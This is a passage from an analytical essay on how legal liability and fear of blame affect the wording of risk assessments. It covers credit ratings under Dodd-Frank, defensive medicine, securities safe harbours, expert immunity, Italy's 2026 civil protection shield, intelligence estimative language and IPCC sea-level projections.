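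Dimitrov and colleagues also checked the timing by moving the start of the "after" period back to July 2009, when the first bill contained few provisions on rating agencies, and to December 2009, when revised bills contained the main ones. The estimated extra effect in industries with little competition grew as the law became more certain, from 0.34 to 0.75 and then to 0.91 at its passage. An effect of the law should produce this pattern, but so should a gradual loss of confidence after the financial crisis.

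The 2001 recession offers a comparison because no such law had passed then. Ratings also fell afterwards and false warnings became more frequent, so agencies can evidently become more conservative after a bad period without new liability. However, the change was no greater where agencies had more reputation to lose, and investors did not react less to downgrades.

Tougher rules have not always made ratings worse. Cheng and Neamtiu, cited by Dimitrov and colleagues, found that agencies issued more timely downgrades and more accurate ratings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Scrutiny may have improved ratings in that decade before lawsuits made them worse in the next.

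Another possible explanation is that Dodd-Frank also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. When fewer rules depend on whether a bond is investment grade, even a perfectly accurate downgrade should matter less to investors. In line with this, *The Game Changer*, a study of firms' use of multiple ratings, found that after the Act, companies near the boundary between investment and speculative grade were less likely to seek a third rating, and that third ratings had a much weaker effect on borrowing costs. The timing limits how much this can explain, because the sample of Dimitrov and colleagues ended before the new rules took effect, in September 2011 for the SEC and January 2013 for one of the main banking regulators. Investors may have anticipated the changes, though.

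*Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the law, firms with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar unrated firms. This study has the comparison group that the ratings study lacks, but it measures how companies responded to a greater risk of a downgrade, not why the agencies downgraded them. If the agencies did so to protect themselves from liability, their over-warning caused economic harm.

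Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in registration statements, the documents a company files before selling securities to the public. The agencies' clearest response was to quickly refuse to let companies include their ratings there. The market for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, froze. The SEC then suspended the new liability for these securities, but it stayed in force for ordinary corporate bonds.

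Reputation explains this refusal less well than it explains the lower ratings. The agencies continued to rate companies and withdrew their ratings only from the documents that carried the new liability. They also responded immediately, and the evidence for their response does not depend on a statistical model. An official body that faced liability for probabilities in one kind of report might likewise leave them out of that report but still calculate them, much as Italy's geophysics institute has done with its forecasts.

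### What doctors say and what they do

Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, face a choice like the one in the threshold model. They can recall a woman for more tests and risk a false alarm, or tell her that nothing looks wrong and risk missing a cancer. Lawsuits have given American radiologists reason to worry about missed cancers. In 2002 the average payment in a mammography lawsuit was $438,000, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

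Joann Elmore of the University of Washington and colleagues surveyed radiologists in three states and published the results in 2005. According to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 76% of the 124 who replied were concerned about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5% said their concern had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. About a third had considered giving up reading mammograms. According to Health Imaging's *Medical malpractice worries provoke more breast biopsies*, 72.4% said their concern had led them to recommend more follow-up imaging.

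Elmore's team could check these statements because it had linked the survey to records of what the radiologists did. In AuntMinnie's *Part II*, an interview about the study, Elmore said that the answers were not directly associated with performance in practice. Radiologists who reported more fear did not call back noticeably more women.

Elmore suggested that there was too little variation to find a link, because most of the radiologists had high recall rates and all of them placed themselves near the top of a five-point scale of concern. That explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the figure of 76% who expressed concern, which leaves about 30 radiologists who did not. Comparing them with the other 94 could have revealed a large difference in recall rates, though probably not a small one. The study also cannot rule out that the threat of lawsuits raises recall rates among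 all American radiologists, including those who are not concerned about it. American radiologists do recall more women than radiologists in other countries do, but health systems differ in many other ways.

The result is still a reason to be cautious about testimony. These doctors sincerely reported that fear had changed their recommendations, but the records did not support this. They also thought that lawsuits influenced their colleagues more than themselves. Most predictions about scientists after L'Aquila also rest on testimony, and often on opinions about what other people would do.

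A follow-up survey found that the radiologists greatly overestimated their risk of being sued. In 2002 they put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41%, while only 8% reported a claim in the previous five, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%. So people can overestimate their legal risk several times over, even in a profession with plenty of lawsuits to learn from. Earthquake scientists have almost no lawsuits to learn from, so their estimates may be even less accurate.

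Studies of caesarean sections come closer to measuring the effect of legal exposure, because some of them use actual lawsuits. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation as a driver*, a review, reports that in one American study 17.2% of clinicians who had faced a lawsuit recommended the operation, compared with 11.3% of the others. The lawsuits may not explain this gap, because the clinicians who faced them may already have practised differently. Another American study in the review found that a lawsuit had only a modest effect on obstetricians and their immediate hospital colleagues.

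According to the same review, doctors can become fearful just by hearing about someone else's lawsuit. A 2026 survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, found something similar. Among those with a colleague who had faced litigation, 83% said they had reconsidered a medical decision because they might be sued, compared with 54% of the rest. A famous trial could plausibly affect forecasters who were never at risk themselves. But these are self-reports, which the mammography study gives some reason to doubt. Doctors who reconsidered a decision also may not have become more cautious, or changed anything at all.

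The closest medical evidence about wording comes from pathologists, who can classify a tumour sample as benign, malignant or "indeterminate". *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, cites a study in which pathologists who worried about litigation tended to need less evidence of disease before choosing either "indeterminate" or "malignant". The earlier cost model predicts both shifts, but they could cancel out in a simple count of indeterminate diagnoses, because the first adds to that category and the second takes away from it.

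This is the only result here that links fear of liability to vaguer language. However, the study measured the pathologists' worry about liability rather than their actual exposure to it, and cautious people may both worry more and diagnose more disease. In the wider literature, more than half of the articles in the review cited fear of litigation as a cause of unnecessary tests or diagnoses, but several studies found that it was not a major reason for ordering tests.

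### Alarm, silence and vagueness compared

This evidence shows more over-warning and silence than vagueness, perhaps partly because researchers have studied bond ratings and mammogram recalls, which are easy to count and leave little room for vague answers. An expert panel writing in ordinary prose has much more freedom to be vague, so the ratings study cannot show that such a panel would over-warn instead. The study does suggest that requiring a fixed scale would not remove the influence of liability, because assessors could still choose a higher risk category or decline to give one.

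| Case | What raised exposure or fear | Change in output | Evidence that liability caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontake alert label | Lawsuit in 2017 | Vaguer and slightly more alarming in 2015 | None, because the change came before the lawsuit |
| Chilean tsunami warnings | Prosecutions announced in 2012 | Not established | None, and dismissals and technical failures offer rival explanations for any change |
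| US bond ratings | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | More alarming and less informative | Moderate, with a large sample but no unexposed agencies |
| Ratings in US registration statements | Expert liability under the same Act | Scarcer | Fairly strong, because agencies withdrew only from the documents that carried the liability |
| Mammography | Differences in radiologists' fear | More alarming by their own account, but not in the records | Weak |
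| Caesarean sections | Lawsuits against clinicians | More recommendations to operate | Weak to moderate, with mixed results |
| Tumour diagnoses | Differences in pathologists' fear | Both vaguer and more alarming | Weak, because the study measured worry rather than exposure |

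## What happens when liability is reduced or removed

If fear of liability distorts what assessors say, removing the liability should undo some of the distortion. Lawmakers have tried this in medicine, finance and disaster warning, with mixed results. American companies published more forecasts after Congress protected them from lawsuits, but auditors, whom the same act protected, gave fewer warnings before bankruptcies. The effect of legal protection seems to depend on whether speaking used to expose people to lawsuits, as with forecasts, or protect them from lawsuits, as with auditors' warnings.

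### Immunity, safe harbours and indemnities

An immunity blocks claims over anything an assessor says as part of the protected job. United Nations experts have this kind of immunity for their official statements. A safe harbour protects only assessors who meet stated conditions, such as following a published guideline. An indemnity leaves the claim in place, but someone else, usually the employer or the state, pays the damages and legal fees. Lawmakers can also raise the degree of fault that a court must find to hold an assessor liable. If only gross negligence counts, meaning a serious departure from proper care, the assessor is in effect immune for smaller mistakes.

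These shields can affect wording differently. In the earlier cost model, abolishing the legal part of every penalty did not make a vague assessor more precise, because it also lowered the expected cost of being vague. A safe harbour can instead cover only assessors who publish a probability and can show that they used an accepted method. In the model, publishing the number had an expected cost of 0.49 if courts judged the method and 2.27 if they judged the outcome, compared with 0.89 for a vague statement. An assessor who thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will judge the outcome faces an expected cost of 1.03 for publishing the number, and so stays vague. If the safe harbour cuts that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 0.67 and the assessor publishes the number.

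So the protection can be imperfect, but the assessor has to believe in it. A safe harbour with unclear conditions may not convince them.

An indemnity does less. It removes the financial loss but leaves the years of litigation, the cross-examination and the damage to the assessor's name.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The cleanest evidence on immunity comes from the US military. Researchers rarely find a setting where some patients can sue their doctors and similar patients cannot, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. The Military Health System, a $50 billion-a-year programme for military personnel and their families, is one such setting. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members can. Both groups can sue over care in civilian hospitals.

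Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied what happened when hospitals on military bases closed and patients moved to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Active-duty patients went from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could. Their family members also changed hospitals, but could sue both before and after.

Comparing the two groups matters because civilian hospitals might spend more on everyone. Suppose that after a closure, spending per patient rose from $1,000 to $1,100 among active-duty patients and from $1,000 to $1,050 among family members. The $50 increase in both groups would reflect the change of hospital, and the extra $50 among active-duty patients would be the effect of liability. Frakes and Gruber's actual estimate was about as large. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

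This is better evidence than the surveys of American radiologists, because it measures what doctors did and has a comparison group. It also suggests the effect is modest, since 95% of the spending remained when nobody could sue. The true effect might be somewhat larger, because military doctors treat both kinds of patient and may have settled into one routine for all of them.

Unnecessary tests resemble over-warning because both guard against blame for a missed danger. If that comparison holds, the military study shows that immunity can slightly reduce over-warning without causing more missed events. The study cannot show how immunity affects vague language, because it measured spending, not what doctors wrote.

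Ordinary legal reforms seem to reassure doctors much less than one would expect. Many American states have limited malpractice claims, for instance by capping the damages juries can award. Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits Are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms*, found that doctors in states with such reforms were only slightly less afraid of being sued than doctors elsewhere.

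One likely reason is that a cap lowers the payout but does not stop the lawsuit. A doctor who dreads being accused, or spending years defending the case, gains little from a smaller award that an insurer would probably have paid anyway. Doctors may also not know how much their state's law protects them. Radiologists who think their risk of being sued is several times higher than it is might not notice a small drop in the true risk.

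The military rule is much simpler, because one class of patients cannot sue. A liability shield would probably need to be about that simple to change what risk assessors write.

### More forecasts and fewer warnings

In December 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Companies had complained that shareholders sued them whenever their share price fell and cited any forecast that turned out too optimistic as evidence of fraud.

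The act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as a forecast of next year's profits. A company could qualify by adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might make the results differ. Even without them, investors who sued had to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that forecasts by the high-technology firms they studied became more common after the act.

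Auditors did not get this safe harbour, but the act reduced their liability in another way. Previously, investors in a failed company could try to recover their whole loss from the auditor, often the only defendant with any money left. After 1995, an auditor who had not knowingly broken the law generally paid only in proportion to its blame for the loss.

Auditors also have to issue a risk warning, called a "going-concern" opinion, if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the coming year. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, studied companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely to have warned about them after the Reform Act than before it.

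The two results are consistent because companies risked being sued for making forecasts, while auditors risked being sued for failing to give warnings. A company that said nothing about next year's profits gave investors no forecast to sue over, so silence was safest. Reducing the penalty for a failed forecast made speaking less risky. An auditor was in most danger when it gave no warning about a company that then collapsed. Issuing a going-concern opinion offered some protection, which became less valuable when the penalty for missing a bankruptcy was reduced.

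The threshold formula from the cost model, F / (F + M), gives the size of the shift for any set of penalties. Say an unnecessary warning costs the auditor 1 unit (F) because the client leaves, and a missed bankruptcy costs 4 (M). The auditor warns when the chance of bankruptcy exceeds 1/5, or 20%. If the act reduces the cost of a missed bankruptcy to 1.5, the threshold rises to 1/2.5, or 40%. A company with a 30% chance of bankruptcy would therefore get a warning before the act but not after it.

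It is harder to say whether investors lost anything. A study of bankrupt companies can count the bankruptcies that auditors failed to warn about, but not the false alarms, because none of the companies survived. If auditors had been warning too often out of fear, a higher threshold for warning would also have spared some healthy companies a damaging opinion.

Neither result proves that the act was the cause. The act covered the whole country at once, and the American economy was growing strongly in the late 1990s. That growth could have made managers more willing to forecast and auditors less worried.

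Later researchers tried to solve this problem by using legal changes that affected only some companies, but they disagree about the direction of the effect. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) studied state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. States adopted these laws in different years, so companies in states without them served as a comparison. Companies disclosed more after the laws took effect, including more earnings forecasts. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used three legal events that changed the risk of shareholder lawsuits, and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose.

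Both findings could be right, because the lawsuits differ. Investors who sue over a fall in the share price often argue that managers hid bad news. Managers can defend themselves by announcing bad news early, so a forecast of poor results can protect them as a warning can protect an auditor. When that kind of lawsuit becomes less likely, they have less reason to make the announcement. A suit on the company's behalf is more often about how directors ran the business, and a manager who worries about one may prefer not to publish anything that shareholders could use. This explanation is plausible, but it was constructed to fit findings already known, and the financial studies alone are not enough to predict the effect of a new liability shield with confidence.

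Lawmakers asked for meaningful cautionary statements, but a company that wants protection has a reason to list everything that might go wrong, whether or not it thinks those things are likely, and its lawyers will tend to list too much. A safe harbour of this type can therefore increase both the number of forecasts and the number of needless hedges. If a shield for risk assessors instead required a stated probability and a record of how the assessor reached it, the incentive to hedge would be weaker.

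### Shields written for warnings

California has a law designed to protect earthquake scientists and the officials they advise from liability. Section 955.1 of its Government Code covers warnings that the governor may issue about earthquake predictions judged scientifically valid. The state, its agencies and its employees are not liable for injuries that result from issuing or not issuing a warning. The protection also covers the fact-gathering and evaluation beforehand.

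Because the law covers both decisions, it avoids the lopsided effect of the 1995 act. It removes the legal parts of both M and F from the threshold formula. The reputational parts remain and can still push an official toward either decision.

During the Bombay Beach swarm of 2009, California's earthquake council gave officials an explicit numerical range. This is consistent with the idea that experts protected from liability give numbers, but scientific custom may explain it just as well. The state issued no public advisory, so the immunity was evidently not enough to get the number to the public. High estimates have been too rare to test the law's effect statistically.

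In October 1998, Congress temporarily limited liability for statements about the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew about their own systems, because a customer might sue if a reassuring statement proved wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act protected such statements unless the claimant could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew they were false, meant to mislead or recklessly disregarded their accuracy.

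The act also restricted the use of a company's labelled disclosures as evidence against it. A similar rule in Italy might have kept Judge Billi from using Enzo Boschi's 1995 forecast against him.

The act's effect on disclosure would be very hard to isolate. It applied to every company at once, the deadline was 14 months away, and in August 1998 the federal market regulator had already told listed companies what to disclose about the problem. Companies would have said more in 1999 even without a shield. The act is therefore not evidence that a shield works, but its drafting is useful because it protected honest mistakes without protecting lies.

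### Experts who lost their immunity

The United Kingdom increased liability instead. For centuries the law had protected witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence, and expert witnesses had shared this protection. On 30 March 2011, in *Jones v Kaney*, the Supreme Court removed the protection for experts sued for negligence by their own clients.

A drunk driver hit Paul Jones's motorcycle and injured him. His lawyers hired Sue Kaney, a clinical psychologist, who concluded that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. After a telephone discussion with the other side's expert, Kaney signed a joint statement denying that he had the disorder and describing him as deceitful. Jones had to settle for much less than he had hoped. According to the account on which the courts decided the appeal, Kaney later said that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed on the telephone, and that she had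 felt some pressure to sign it.

The expert was completely immune from being sued by her client, yet she signed something she did not believe. Liability played no part in this. Like Claudio Eva at the L'Aquila meeting, she appears to have given way to another person.

Supporters of the immunity argued that it kept experts candid. An expert owes the court an honest opinion, even one that damages the client's case, and might hesitate to concede a point if the client could sue. Five of the seven judges rejected this argument. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought that an expert who conceded a point honestly and competently would have little to fear, because the client had hired the expert to do that. He also pointed to barristers, who had lost their own immunity in 2000. People had predicted that this would make barristers less willing to tell courts things that hurt their clients,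 but he saw no sign that it had.

Lord Hope and Lady Hale dissented. They thought the court was removing a long-standing protection without knowing the consequences, and Lady Hale would have left the matter to law reformers. Their objection is fair, since the majority relied on an analogy between two professions, though the people who predicted a chilling effect had no measurements either.

The ruling also left much of the protection in place. Experts still cannot be sued for defamation over what they say in court, or for negligence by the other side in a case. It therefore exposed experts only to claims from their own clients, who would rather they conceded less. If liability distorts candour, experts should have made fewer concessions in joint statements after March 2011. Researchers could check this by comparing statements made before and after the ruling in similar injury cases. Counting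 the experts who say they are worried would be easier but less informative, as the mammography surveys showed.

### Italy's new criminal shield

Fourteen years after the L'Aquila verdict, Italy has shielded its civil protection service against criminal charges. Parliament gave the law final approval on 21 October 2026. Italpress' *Mattarella promulga la legge sulla Protezione Civile e scrive a Meloni* (2026) reported on 12 November that President Sergio Mattarella had signed it that month.

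The government gives its reasons in *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), the bill that the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, sent to the Senate in January. The bill describes a resolution by an association of hill towns in Friuli, in the north-east. On 17 April 2025 the association's assembly demanded that volunteers, coordinators and mayors be free of criminal liability unless they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It also committed its mayors to immediately suspend all the work of their local civil protection groups except training volunteers and giving talks in schools.

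This is an example of abstention, and the mayors gave liability as the reason. But like the 2012 resignations from the Major Risks Commission, it was also a form of pressure, since the assembly reserved the right to take stronger action until it got the law it wanted. The suspended work was mostly practical, so we can learn little from the episode about how people word a risk assessment.

Officials did have reason to fear liability. On 18 January 2017 an avalanche destroyed a hotel at Rigopiano, in the same region as L'Aquila, and killed 29 of the 40 people there. *La responsabilità penale dei pubblici amministratori per eventi fortuiti naturali* (Stea, 2026) follows the case through the courts. The trial judge acquitted the regional civil protection officials and convicted the mayor, who had not ordered the hotel's evacuation. In March 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both results and ordered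 a new appeal hearing. It reasoned that an avalanche gives no warning signs, so prevention has to begin years earlier with assessing the danger, and that the region had never drawn up its map of avalanche-prone places. On 11 February 2026 the appeal court in Perugia sentenced three former regional managers to two years each and acquitted the former mayor.

The managers' offence was failing to assess a risk at all. After the L'Aquila appeals, an Italian expert who said little in a meeting ran little legal risk. The Rigopiano case increased the legal risk for officials who fail to produce an assessment when they have a duty to, which might well lead to more hazard maps. A liability shield that covered all omissions would also remove that incentive.

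The criminal lawyer Gianfranco Martiello, in a volume by D'Alessandro, Catino and colleagues (2026), also criticizes the ruling for the chain of assumptions linking the missing map to the deaths. The Supreme Court assumed that the map would have led to a second, more detailed one, and that officials would then have refused permission to renovate the hotel or closed it in winter. Martiello compares this to a cumulative folk song in which each verse is harder to believe than the last. If a chain has three links, each 80% likely, the whole chain is only about 51% likely. Officials who read the ruling this way could reasonably conclude that they might be convicted over almost any missing document.

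### What the shield covers

The version of the bill that the Senate passed on 4 August 2026 combines a safe harbour with a limited immunity for ordinary negligence (reproduced in Camera dei deputati, *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile*, 2026).

| Protection | Who gets it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment for a negligent offence | Political authorities, staff and volunteers | They followed the official guidelines, or good practice if there were none, and these suited the particular case |
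| Punishment only for gross negligence | Volunteers | In all civil protection work |
| Punishment only for gross negligence | Political authorities and staff | Only for urgent measures while managing an emergency |
| The court must take account of scientific uncertainty, foreseeability, urgency, the quality of the data and the available resources | All of them | Whenever a court assesses negligence |

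The Senate committee made the shield much wider than the government had proposed. Parliament's research staff compared the two texts in an analysis that the Camera dei deputati published the day before the vote. The original bill covered only manslaughter and negligent injury, and only when they resulted from lack of skill rather than carelessness. The committee extended the shield to every negligent offence, dropped the restriction to lack of skill, and added the rules on gross negligence.

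The law protects forecasters less than rescuers. Forecasting counts as civil protection work, so the safe harbour applies to it. But a professional who assesses a swarm of small tremors before any disaster is probably not taking urgent measures in an emergency, and could still be convicted for ordinary negligence. Their protection depends on the guidelines, which the government must issue within 12 months of the law taking effect.

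It also depends on whether a judge later agrees that the guidelines suited the case, and the judge will know that people died. A 2017 law set a similar condition for Italian doctors, exempting them from punishment for lack of skill if they had followed suitable guidelines. Within a year, the Supreme Court ruled that they remained liable for even slight carelessness, for choosing guidelines that did not fit the patient, and for gross lack of skill in carrying out the right ones. The civil protection law does cover carelessness, but it keeps the test of suitability. An anxious forecaster may still think a court is too likely to judge by the outcome.

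Coverage of scientists is uneven. The shield covers everyone in the service's operational bodies, which include the national geophysics institute under Article 13 of the *Codice della protezione civile* (2018). The seismologists who run OEF-Italy, the system that calculates weekly earthquake probabilities, should therefore qualify. The Senate's text does not mention the Major Risks Commission. A commission member who works for the institute would seem to be covered, but a member who is a university professor might not be, even though both give the same advice in the same meeting.

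If the text had applied to the L'Aquila case, the experts would have had to prove that they followed good practice, because no official protocol for communicating earthquake forecasts existed in 2009. The duty to weigh scientific uncertainty and each person's role would have made it harder for Billi to convict all seven on much the same reasoning. Bernardo De Bernardinis, who told a television reporter that there was no danger, would probably still have been convicted, because a guideline is unlikely to recommend such a statement. The courts might have reached the same final outcome without six scientists facing prison for two years.

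The shield could encourage explicit probabilities if the guidelines call for them. A forecaster who published the institute's figure, with its range and method, could then point to both the guideline and a record of the uncertainty at the time. But the guidelines could just as easily prescribe a standard sentence about continued attention, and the law would equally protect assessors who used it. The government has not yet written the guidelines, which will heavily influence what assessors write under the new law.

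Mattarella signed the law but, in a letter to the prime minister and the heads of both chambers, questioned whether parliament should create separate rules on criminal liability for particular sectors. He pointed out that other professions might ask for the same treatment and called for one coherent framework, according to Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026). Regional and local governments had backed the bill in March, according to the Conferenza Unificata (2026), the forum where they meet the national government, but the municipalities' association wanted to reword the article on liability. Giornale di Brescia's *Scudo penale alla Protezione civile* quotes one local beneficiary of the law as saying that they do not want to be a privileged category.

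It is too early to know whether the law changes any warnings. Luca Ferraris and two colleagues, writing in the same volume as Martiello, have analysed how often regions issued alerts before and after prosecutions in Calabria, Marche and Liguria, and researchers could test the law's effect by extending that series past November 2026. If fear of prosecution had been causing over-warning, the alert rate should fall, after allowing for the weather. A fall as soon as the law took effect would suggest that officials were reacting to news of the legal protection, while a fall only after the guidelines appeared would suggest that they were reading the conditions attached to it. The Perugia convictions complicate the comparison, because they raised officials' legal exposure only nine months before the president signed the law. The minister has to report to parliament on the law every two years, and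 the government could publish the figures then.

### What an indemnity cannot cover

An indemnity is the easiest protection to grant, because it needs no change in the rules of negligence. It lets an employer pay for an assessor's defence lawyer and compensate victims, but it is of little use against the threat of prison, which frightened Italian scientists.

The new Italian law entitles managers and staff of regional and local civil protection offices to this kind of legal protection in civil and criminal proceedings that arise from their work. According to the government's notes on the bill, their employment contracts already provided for this. The law does not extend the entitlement to unpaid outside experts such as those on the Major Risks Commission, for whom Franco Gabrielli once sought similar protection without success.

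British advisers are better protected against civil claims, though not always as well as they assume. *The impact of earthquakes on making science public* (Nerlich, 2012) reprints the statistician David Spiegelhalter's personal lessons from L'Aquila, one of which was to make sure that an indemnity was in place. He had found that people asking for advice rarely thought much about the adviser's legal position, and that outsiders who advised a hospital trust could not assume they were covered. He added that even in Britain an indemnity would not cover a criminal prosecution like the Italian one.

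He also resolved to say less. He would give advice only when he was confident that he or a trusted professional would communicate the findings, in carefully chosen language and according to a plan agreed beforehand, and he would stay off social media on the subject. An official indemnity would not have changed either resolution, and both seem sensible for reasons that have little to do with the courts. A communication plan, for example, might have prevented De Bernardinis's interview.

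## Hedging by assessors who face no lawsuits

Assessors whom hardly anyone can sue also hedge, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason for hedging. American intelligence analysts work for the state, usually in secret, and someone harmed by a wrong estimate has practically no way to take the analyst to court. Yet analysts were writing vaguely about probabilities in 1951, and in 2015 one of their agencies was still telling them not to use percentages. Climate scientists and clinicians who assess violent patients have also avoided numbers or played down their worst expectations, and the reasons they give mostly have little to do with the law.

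### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the wording. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

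About twenty specialists had worked on the text before the board and the agency chiefs approved it. Nobody seems to have chosen the phrase to protect themselves. The members believed they agreed, and the phrase was vague enough that they could go on believing it. Giving a number would have forced them to argue, because someone who thinks the chance is 20% cannot sign a report that puts it at 80%. Committees can therefore produce vague statements even when no member fears blame.

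Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the usual phrases fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases but settled on five because they decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their chart gave each phrase a central figure and a margin, which work out as follows.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 40% to 60% |
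| Probably not | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2% to 12% |

Kent's chart would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but it works badly for rare disasters. It has no phrase for a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, which falls between "almost certainly not" and impossible. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", so an expert who followed the chart and called that earthquake "unlikely" would have put the chance at 20% or more, at least 200 times the true figure.

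Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted. They thought a writer could convey only a general impression of such speculative matters, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this was true.

He also described a less respectable motive. When an estimate is difficult, he wrote, analysts look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility", such as "serious possibility", "reportedly" or "appears". He had spent almost fourteen years editing this kind of defensive wording, and he never mentions a lawsuit. Analysts were also under pressure to give an estimate. If they wrote that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for or threatened to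 get the figure from somebody less qualified.

Kent gave up on a binding vocabulary, and the CIA's later introduction to his essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions. Heard's (2019) review of *War and Chance*, a book on the subject, in the CIA's journal still opened with Kent's quarrel with the poets.

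### What numbers do to officials

Intelligence agencies usually defend vague language by saying that numbers would look more scientific than they are. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate stated that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence issued a scale that attached numerical ranges to words, but that year the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the agencies' argument on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

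In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or military aid mission. Some saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and others saw them as percentages, such as 65%. Percentages lowered online respondents' support by an average of 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, whereas an illusion of rigour should have made people readier to act. Among 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, percentages lowered support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised willingness to wait for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Another 208 officials, who considered all three missions, showed no clear change in support.

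The second experiment gave some support to using phrases instead of percentages. Participants judged the chances on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because their estimates were too close to 0 and 100. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. The gap came mainly from the weakest assessors, and there was no significant difference between the two formats among those who did better than the median.

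The agencies therefore had one bad reason for avoiding numbers and one fairly good one, and they might be able to fix the problem behind the good one. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Friedman and colleagues also considered whether fear of blame might lead analysts to shade their percentages towards 50%, since an analyst can redefine "likely" after the event but not 80%. The officials who gave percentages instead made more extreme judgements, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. But nobody was going to criticise them for a wrong answer in a survey, so the result, though good evidence about how people handle a scale, is poor evidence about what they would publish under their own names.

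Officials do privately estimate probabilities when a decision requires it. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". These estimates differed less than those on Kent's board, and the disagreement was visible to everyone because it was stated in numbers.

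Analysts face blame, though rarely from a court. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that critics attack the agencies both for threats they miss and for threats that turn out not to exist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused them of missing the danger, and after the invasion of Iraq, of seeing weapons that were not there. In the earlier model, this makes both M and F large without any legal component, and vagueness can still be the choice that brings the least blame.

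### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws its authors from all over the world. Some American climate scientists have fought legal battles over their work, but these could hardly explain the panel's habits. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

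The best figures are for sea level rise. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the observed rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. The 2007 report projected a total rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, but left out future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the available models handled it badly. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

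The 2007 report stated what it had left out, and several of its authors told interviewers that this was the best judgment possible at the time, so the omission did not conceal what they believed. A hurried reader could still have taken 0.59 metres for the worst case. The IPCC authors could instead have presented their range as a probable lower bound.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, gave more direct evidence of a gap between belief and wording. He told the researchers in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report", and he put this down to the danger of crying wolf. Defensive wording would be expected to produce such a gap, but this is one scientist's account of what other people thought, and nobody had recorded their guesses beforehand.

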